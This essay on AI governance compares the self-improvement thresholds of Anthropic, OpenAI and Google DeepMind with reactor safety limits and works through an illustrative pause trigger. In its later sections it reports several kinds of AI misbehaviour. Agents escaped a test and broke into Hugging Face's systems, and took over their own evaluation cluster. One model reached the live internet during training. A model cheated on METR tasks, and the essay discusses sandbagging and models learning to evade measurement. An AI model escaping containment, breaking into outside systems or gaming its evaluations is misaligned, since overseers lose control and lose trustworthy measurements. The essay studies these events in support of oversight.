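The variable is how fast models improve, which can differ greatly from researchers' productivity. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered the polls very weak evidence and estimated that the models themselves were improving about twice as fast as before.

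The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares its pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose its models would gain 8 points a year on some index without such help, their best past rate was 12, and they now gain 20. Progress is then 2.5 times the expected rate but only 1.7 times the best past rate. If Anthropic requires progress to be at least double both rates, it has not met the threshold.

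Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment (whether they behave as people intend), and risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

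### OpenAI: an assistant for every researcher, then a fivefold pace

OpenAI sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, the current version of which dates from April 2025. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts two kinds of evidence for this, and either is enough:

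- The model works as a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI treats this as a leading indicator.
- The model brings about an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI treats this as a lagging indicator.

A lot of progress could happen before the lagging indicator is met. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI would have to wait at least three months to be sure the pace had lasted, although evidence of a superhuman researcher might come sooner.

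OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to tighten its security if a model is rated High for self-improvement. If the rating is Critical, the framework requires safeguards while the model is still in development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified them.

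The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that there is no criterion for applying the term "superhuman research-scientist". For GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which OpenAI used no outside evaluators. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed a threshold. This seems right because so much of the company's business depends on that judgement, though outsiders would need access to unreleased models to make it.

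*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework. OpenAI still applied the framework when it classified its Astra model in September 2026.

### Google DeepMind: critical levels with alerts below them

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. In the September 2025 version, one level for machine learning research applies when the company has used a model to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates. The company has to judge what counts as substantial. Another level applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

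The response is mainly better security, to keep others from stealing the model, and safeguards on its use. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has also applied its safety review for these levels to large-scale use of models inside the company. This matters because a model can speed up AI research without being released.

Google DeepMind also places warnings below its critical levels. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised "early warning evaluations", run often enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level. In the 2025 framework, the company called the scores that trigger a response "alert thresholds". When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan, which may pause deployment or further development until the company can apply adequate measures.

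Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 17 April 2026, added tracked capability levels in some areas, which help the company spot risks earlier. Its contents page lists a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade oversight and understand its own circumstances. For machine learning research it lists only critical levels. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the new section on governance is thin and that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement.

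### Where the thresholds fit among reactor limits

None of the three companies uses reactor terms, so placing their thresholds among the reactor limits is a matter of interpretation.

| Threshold | Required response | Closest reactor counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: progress doubles | Planned monitoring, security work and reports | Analytical limit |
| Anthropic: a model could replace all researchers | The same | Safety limit |
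| OpenAI: High | Stronger security | Limiting condition for operation |
| OpenAI: Critical | Halt until safeguards are specified | Safety limit |
| Google DeepMind: critical levels | Security and safeguards on use | Safety limit |
| Google DeepMind: alert thresholds | Response plan, which may include a hold | Trip setting |

Anthropic's doubling threshold resembles an analytical limit because extra protection should be starting by the time the threshold is reached, with more acceleration still to come. But engineers set an analytical limit by calculating that a shutdown starting at that value will come soon enough. Anthropic chose a factor of two without a comparable calculation of how long its protections would take to work or how much faster progress would be by then.

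The thresholds for full automation are closer to safety limits. Once AI systems can do all the research, progress is no longer slowed by the need for human researchers, and an intelligence explosion becomes hard to rule out. Google DeepMind's definition refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm", which resembles the definition of a safety limit as the point where engineers can no longer rule out damage. Only OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at such a threshold, and no outside authority has to approve the restart.

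OpenAI's High level works more like a limiting condition for operation, because it requires certain protections to be in place while work continues. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, like trip settings, are set below the level they protect. But they prompt people to decide what to do, as a control room alarm does, whereas a trip shuts the reactor down automatically.

### A margin in computing power

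Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety margin comparable to those used for reactors. It was measured in effective compute, the computing power that goes into a model adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous capability.

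The factor of six allowed for growth between tests. In the worst case, a model that had just passed one test could grow fourfold before the next. The remaining margin would then be:

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

Anthropic could therefore continue training while it ran the tests. The fourfold growth corresponds to instrument drift between calibrations, and the factor of 1.5 corresponds to the rest of the margin. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would use up the factor of 1.5 in about two months. If it grew a hundredfold a year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, it would do so in about one month. A fixed margin in compute therefore gives less time when progress accelerates, although a pause trigger needs more time then.

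Anthropic never confirmed that it had the sixfold margin. When it replaced the policy in October 2024, it reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, because its methods could not confidently predict the distance to the threshold. It had relied instead on observations and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk as long as capabilities improved smoothly, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

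The new policy also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. Avoiding rushed tests was a reasonable aim, but reactor engineers who test an instrument half as often have to allow for more drift, and Anthropic had just given up its fixed allowance.

Google DeepMind's first framework also measured the interval between tests in effective compute and aimed for a safety buffer. Its alert thresholds are still meant to leave a margin, but they are scores on particular tests, so their distance from the critical level depends on how well those tests predict dangerous capability.

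### The readings in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic used a different AI R&D threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The company then argued in a risk report that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

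According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests based on individual tasks had saturated by August, so a better model could no longer score much higher. The reactor trips set too near the end of an instrument's range had a similar problem. Anthropic came to rely more on the overall pace of progress, and several estimates of that pace appeared within a few months.

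| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 times |
| The private version, one indicator, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's report of 5 November | 1.9 times |

The August figures show how much wording matters when a result is near a threshold. Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its work by a factor of two. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two.

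METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

In its September system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling caused by AI. But in its index of AI R&D automation, the share of work that Claude "led", under human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and its policy sets no threshold for the index.

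METR's November figure comes from the most thorough outside check. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on unreleased models, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and found that index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

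Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

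METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple calculation, AI then accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so its contribution alone would raise the pace to 1.72 times the old rate. Under Anthropic's definition, though, the whole doubling counts as long as AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it.

The threshold of 2 was therefore well within the measurement's uncertainty, and readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

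In filings for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added on 2 November that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced in a filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's future progress.

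Counting expected progress is sensible because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. A company that waited for a clear doubling would act late, much as a reactor would trip late if its designers ignored the delay in the pressure sensor. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it had removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

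Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. The danger he described is real, but the redactions leave the public with a result and no way to check how it was measured.

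### What set off the pauses of 2026

Several times in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed some of their work. In each case the company itself decided whether to stop and when to resume.

| Work that stopped | What set it off | What would allow it to resume |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: some training of its latest models | An incident, and tests for a preset cyber threshold | Stronger safeguards |
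| Anthropic, August: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Incidents during evaluations | Changes over several weeks |
| OpenAI, September: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An incident during training | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |
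| Anthropic, November: first stage of training its next model | No single event | At least six weeks, and enough safety progress |

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July in which its AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the incident, the Astra finding and rapid progress in the company's internal research as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

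OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) aimed at deployment for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was at the Critical level. This pause came closest to being caused by a preset limit, though the limit concerned hacking rather than AI research.

The framework left room for disagreement about when that limit applied. After the July incident, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if such an attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. About two weeks later, after testing Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level.

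Anthropic's pause in August came after it disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Its policy set no number of such incidents at which work had to stop.

The trigger for OpenAI's September pause was smaller. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network fault to reach the live internet, where it used a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused other work with its most capable models.

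The company also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This 30-minute delay is one of the few measured delays in the field, though a system that designers have improved in response to an incident should do well on that incident. Such monitoring uses about 20 percent more computing power, as Constantin reported.

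OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the safeguards the company now uses. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from there to release. The company did not give a numerical level of safety at which it would restart the work it paused in September. On 1 December it was still unclear from press reports whether the pause had ended.

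Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It had declared its AI R&D threshold met less than three weeks earlier. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and not to any particular incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

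The threshold is a rate of progress, but the delay is a fixed six weeks. If progress is twice as fast as usual, the delay gives up about twelve weeks of normal progress, assuming other research stops too. Other research probably continues, and can improve the next model while Anthropic waits to train it.

Most of the five pauses followed a worrying test result or something that had already gone wrong. None began because a measured pace of AI research passed a value fixed in advance. Reactors also have rules for such events, but operators do not rely on leaks to decide when to shut down.

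### Who can change a threshold

AI developers can change their thresholds by publishing a new document, and Anthropic made the largest such change on 24 February 2026.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025, a model that crossed a threshold needed specified safeguards. If Anthropic could not put them in place, it had to take equally protective interim measures or restrict the model. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was met. The policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

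Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pledge with safety roadmaps, regular risk reports and recommendations for the industry. The company no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the science of testing models had not shown clearly whether they had crossed thresholds, that governments had done little to impose common rules, and that a single company could hardly meet the highest security standards alone. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

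This last argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not stop an intelligence explosion at another. But it applies to every developer, so if they all accept it, nobody will stop. Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry, that without clear thresholds danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The events of November partly support him. Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold, but the announcement came in a financial filing and was followed by an evaluation of "the implications".

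Anthropic also reworded the threshold. The 2025 version measured progress in effective compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years' growth in one year would have meant an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress from that period into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant the progress of models or the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic specified in April that it meant the progress of models. It also clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

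These changes probably made the threshold easier to apply, since a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute would be hard to measure. But the company also redefined the threshold while it was approaching it. A reactor licensee would need its regulator's approval to change a safety limit.

Anthropic has some internal checks. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

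At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety decisions. In 2025 the company gave itself the option of releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed its thresholds. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

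### Proposals for shared limits

Both companies have since proposed limits that would apply to everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called a complete stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and its benefits would be lost. He suggested legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It would also block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. A blocked training run would come closer to a trip than anything in the current frameworks, since developers could not choose to continue.

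OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first limit, the test would be whether people can still monitor the models' behavior, which OpenAI finds harder as they become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

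OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. It is a continuous number that developers can track throughout training, much like a process variable in a reactor. But its relation to danger can change. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at AI research while its perplexity stayed the same, just as the shrinking fuel pellets of the 1970s raised local power while Westinghouse's instruments kept reading correctly. OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

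## Layered limits for an AI pause trigger

The AI companies' thresholds and proposals each supply part of what a reactor licence contains. A complete pause trigger would need something to protect and a limit on a measurable quantity. It would also need a calculation of how far that quantity keeps rising after the alarm, and an alarm setting far enough below the limit to allow for both that rise and measurement error.

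### Earlier uses of nuclear limits

Several AI proposals already borrow from nuclear regulation, mostly its figures on acceptable risk. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a single project to build AI about as capable as people. The project's technical teams would have to show a board that the risk was acceptable before passing each of several preset thresholds. The proposal cites the NRC's expectation that large core meltdowns occur less than once in 10,000 years, but states that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) refers to nuclear regulators in three countries, as well as aviation and shipping agencies.

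*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that outside assessors would estimate the existential risk each company poses, and the government could cap it at about 1 percent a month. Three companies running at that level would reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. The group calls the 1 percent figure enormously high and contrasts it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The figure is also about 1,200 times the monthly equivalent of one meltdown in 10,000 years.

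*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the distinction between a limit and a setting. It recommends placing thresholds where risk becomes "substantial", to leave a margin before it becomes "severe", partly because evaluators may not bring out everything a model can do.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects to the way AI developers borrow safety terms. It argues that without a level of risk that society accepts, these terms can make thresholds seem authoritative when nobody can verify them. Reactor terms can be misused in the same way, since a company could call its threshold a trip setpoint without ever calculating a margin. The terms are useful only if the company does that calculation and makes its assumptions visible.

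An acceptable level of risk can't be used directly to decide when to stop, because no instrument measures risk. The following correspondences therefore go further than these works. They are analogies, and no regulator or company has adopted them as a set.

| Reactor | Pause trigger | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | People's ability to understand, correct and halt AI research | No experiment shows where it fails |
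| Process variable | AI R&D speed-up | Estimates differ widely |
| Safety limit | Highest speed-up at which that ability reasonably holds | Rests on judgement |
| Analytical limit | Speed-up at which halting must start | Needs a forecast of growth and delay |
| Limiting trip setpoint | Analytical limit, less growth between tests and measurement error | The error is poorly known |
| Trip | Halt to specified work | Models and knowledge remain |
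| Limiting condition for operation | Working monitors, a tested way to stop, access for outside evaluators | Companies decide on access |

The AI R&D speed-up is how many times faster AI research proceeds with AI systems doing part of it than it would without them.

### What the safety limit would protect

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and that securing, monitoring and shaping those systems would matter much more once they could build their own successors. The limits therefore need to protect people's control over the research, which means being able to understand what AI systems are doing, correct a system that behaves badly, and halt the work if correction fails.

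A faster pace threatens the first of these through sheer volume. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's reviewers can properly check six months' worth of research, at the old pace, in one month. A ratio like the DNBR then measures their margin:

review ratio = research that people can check ÷ research produced

The ratio is 3 at a twofold speed-up and 1.2 at a fivefold one. Above sixfold it falls below 1, and some work goes unchecked. AI tools could help the reviewers check more, but the reviewers would then depend on systems like the ones they are checking.

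One objection is that the figure of six is made up. Engineers could test for a boiling crisis hundreds of times on electrically heated rods, but there is no comparable test for the loss of human control, and nobody would want to run one at full scale. Companies could run partial tests, for example by hiding known flaws in research output and increasing the amount of output until reviewers start to miss them. This would measure when reviewers become overloaded, but it would be little help in predicting whether they would catch flaws that a model hid on purpose.

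One answer is to set a conservative limit at the edge of the evidence, like the old 785 psig limit for boiling-water reactors. An AI limit could be set at the highest speed-up at which people have demonstrably kept control. But it would need to be raised as experience grew, under pressure from the companies, and each increase would go somewhat beyond the evidence.

Another answer is to set limits on functions, as the NRC's Part 53 allows for reactors without metal cladding. A rule could require a company to show at any time that it can stop every AI agent within an hour, account for all its computing power, and have outsiders reproduce a sample of its results. A company that failed any of these tests would have to pause development. These tests are possible now and don't require an estimate of the speed-up.

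But a drill under ordinary conditions may not show that a shutdown would work in an emergency, because AI systems could act to prevent it, while a reactor does not act against its control rods. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board who was speaking for himself, devoted part of a lecture series to why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face took over the cluster running their own evaluation.

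### A limit from growth theory

Economists have tried to find the point at which AI progress would feed itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems alone are enough to keep speeding up progress, with no growth in human labour or computing power. In their simplest calibrated model it happens when:

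return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capabilities > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 percent change in another. The first compares growth in algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability) with growth in research effort. Both have grown roughly threefold a year, so the first factor is 1. The third is about 6.5 when capabilities are measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second would therefore have to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

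For the current value, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported in a survey over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9 percent per point, though they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The margin is then 15 ÷ 9, or about 1.7.

That margin is fragile, because the same paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year. Using this figure and changing nothing else raises the first factor to ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1, and lowers the required gain to about 7 percent a point, below the current estimate of 9. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper reports no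 data on how much companies spend on such work, so the calculation can't establish whether the industry is above or below the required gain.

Crossing the line would not prove that an explosion had begun, either. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, overall efficiency would no more than double, and the growth spurt would end. A pause during such a spurt would interrupt growth that was about to end anyway. The line could still serve as a safety limit, since a fuel rod that passes the DNBR limit may also survive.

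*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar quantity, a reproduction number for AI research. Above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be fast while the number is still below 1, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. Similarly, during reactor startup, the chain reaction can grow while power is still a tiny fraction of normal. Some plants therefore also trip when neutron flux rises too quickly, and an AI trigger might need to depend on the trend in the speed-up as well as its level.

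### How far progress runs on

Finding the analytical limit requires estimating how long a halt will need to take effect and how much the speed-up will grow in that time.

The following numbers are assumptions for illustration. The safety limit is a fivefold speed-up, the same multiple that OpenAI uses in one of its criteria for Critical self-improvement. Work effectively stops three months after the signal. A single company could probably stop faster, but a pause across several companies requires agreement that the reading is real, an order to stop, and a check that everyone has complied.

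Growth is easier to describe with the uplift, which is the speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI contributes nothing. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated that the uplift in coding was doubling every five months. In surveys of Anthropic employees, reported coding speed rose from 1.25 to 4 times normal in seven months, which implies that the uplift doubled about every two months, or every three and a half after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

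A fivefold speed-up is an uplift of 4. Working back three months:

4 ÷ 2^(3/5) = 2.64

The analytical limit is therefore a speed-up of about 3.6. This assumes that all AI research follows the trend in coding, which probably exaggerates the growth, because experiments and decisions are harder to speed up than programming. It also assumes a steady doubling time. If the pace quickened evenly during the three months, from one doubling every five months to one every three, the speed-up would reach about 5.6 and exceed the safety limit.

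Growth models can only roughly test the assumed overshoot. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive that the growth of AI capabilities must be proportional to the growth of computing power. If that is right, freezing computing power would stop progress almost at once, and the analytical limit could lie close to the safety limit. However, their model assumes that software alone cannot drive an explosion in capabilities, and a pause trigger matters most if it can.

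The effect of software progress can be estimated with the numbers from Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose computing power stops growing at the signal, but researchers keep improving algorithms for three more months. At the historical rate of a threefold gain a year, the index rises by 6.5 × ln 3 × 0.25, or 1.8 points. Each point raises the speed-up by 9 percent, so it goes from 3.6 to about 4.2, which is still below 5.

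But by then research would be running at 3.6 times its historical speed. If returns did not diminish, the index would rise by about 6.5 points and the speed-up would reach about 6.4. The limit lies between the two results. The paper's condition for self-sustaining acceleration was not meant to give a stopping distance, and only the companies have the missing inputs. The paper asks the companies to publish how much computing power goes into AI-run research, how fast algorithms have improved since 2024, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

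### The trip setting

A trip setting has to allow for two more things. Suppose evaluators measure the speed-up every two months, and their readings of the uplift may be too low by a factor of 1.5. The uplift can grow by 2^(2/5), or 1.32, between one test and the next. This growth always goes the same way, like one-directional drift in an instrument, so it counts in full:

4 ÷ 1.52 ÷ 1.32 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33

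| Level | Uplift | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit (assumed) | 4.00 | 5.0 |
| Analytical limit, after allowing three months to halt | 2.64 | 3.6 |
| After also allowing two months between tests | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| Limiting trip setpoint, after also allowing for error | 1.33 | 2.3 |

The pause has to begin at a measured speed-up of 2.3 to keep the true speed-up below 5. In the pressure example for a Westinghouse plant, instrument error took up 3 percent of the distance between normal operation and the safety limit. For the AI trigger, it takes up more than a third of the distance between the trip and the safety limit, on a logarithmic scale.

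The setting is sensitive to the doubling time, which nobody knows well.

| Doubling time of the uplift | Analytical limit | Trip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 3.5 months | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 months | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 months | 2.4 | 1.5 |

With a three-month doubling time, the trip setting falls below the multiple of 2 in Anthropic's threshold, although that threshold measures model progress, not the speed-up.

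At a five-month doubling, halving the time it takes to halt raises the trip setting from 2.3 to 2.6, and cutting the error factor from 1.5 to 1.2 raises it to 2.7. A developer that can halt sooner and measure more accurately can therefore go faster safely. Christiano argues for slowing down now, until developers have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later. The arithmetic gives this argument some support, because a slow or untested way of halting requires a lower trip setting.

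The error factor of 1.5 may be too small. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated Anthropic's pace at about 2 times the old one, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Paces of 2 and 3 correspond to uplifts of 1 and 2, so the true uplift could be double the estimate. With an error factor of 2, the trip setting in the main example drops to 2.0, which is roughly METR's estimate.

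Whether the trigger would have fired then depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. Lifland and colleagues put the pace due to AI alone at 1.7, somewhat below the setting. If the safety limit were tenfold instead of fivefold, the trip setting would be 4 even with the original error factor. The example can't settle whether a pause was due in November 2026, but it does show that the most important disagreement is over where to put the safety limit.

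Forecasts of the doubling time can also change quickly. After METR's report, the AI Futures forecasters expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this before 2029. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance for 2027 below half and notes that small changes in acceleration can greatly change when things happen. A pause rule could fix the method and recalculate the trip setting from the latest data, as some reactor licences now do. The method would have to specify who supplies the data, because a company that wanted a higher trip setting would only need to argue for a longer doubling time.

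### When the reading depends on how evaluators count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so METR had to decide how to score those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
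|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If the uplift reading were that uncertain, the trip in the main example would be set at 2 ÷ 24, an uplift of 0.08. Almost any useful coding assistant could set it off, so the trigger would be no use.

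This measurement had two problems. The highest figure was far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure, like the reactor trips that drifted off the end of their scale. The result also changed more than twentyfold with the scoring rule, even though evaluators agreed about everything that happened in the tests. This second problem has no good counterpart in a pressure channel.

METR also looked at other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. On 9 July, less than two weeks after METR's post, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the model below High for self-improvement. That rating may well have been correct, and OpenAI had internal evidence that METR lacked. But a rule that treats a model as safe when evaluators can't measure it rewards poor measurement. When a reactor's trip channel fails, operators normally place it in the tripped state within a set time, so that fewer of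 the remaining channels need to agree before the reactor shuts down. The AI equivalent would count a model that evaluators can't measure as one vote for a pause.

### A system that affects its own reading

A pressure transmitter may drift, but AI test results can also be distorted deliberately, either by the model or by the company that trains it. The AI Futures Project expects that companies facing limits on capabilities might make their models underperform when tested on AI research. It thinks evaluators could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on such tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained models to underperform.

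These checks would help against a company that cheats crudely, but they would help less if the model itself is cheating. Christiano reports that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The measurements would then show fewer signs of cheating even though they had become less reliable.

This also undermines the statistics. A 95/95 allowance assumes that an instrument's errors in an accident resemble its errors in tests, apart from known effects such as heat. If a model can tell a test from real work and behaves differently in each, more tests will narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. The remedy is to rely partly on quantities that the model's test behaviour can't change, such as records of which computers ran which jobs.

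### Jumps between models

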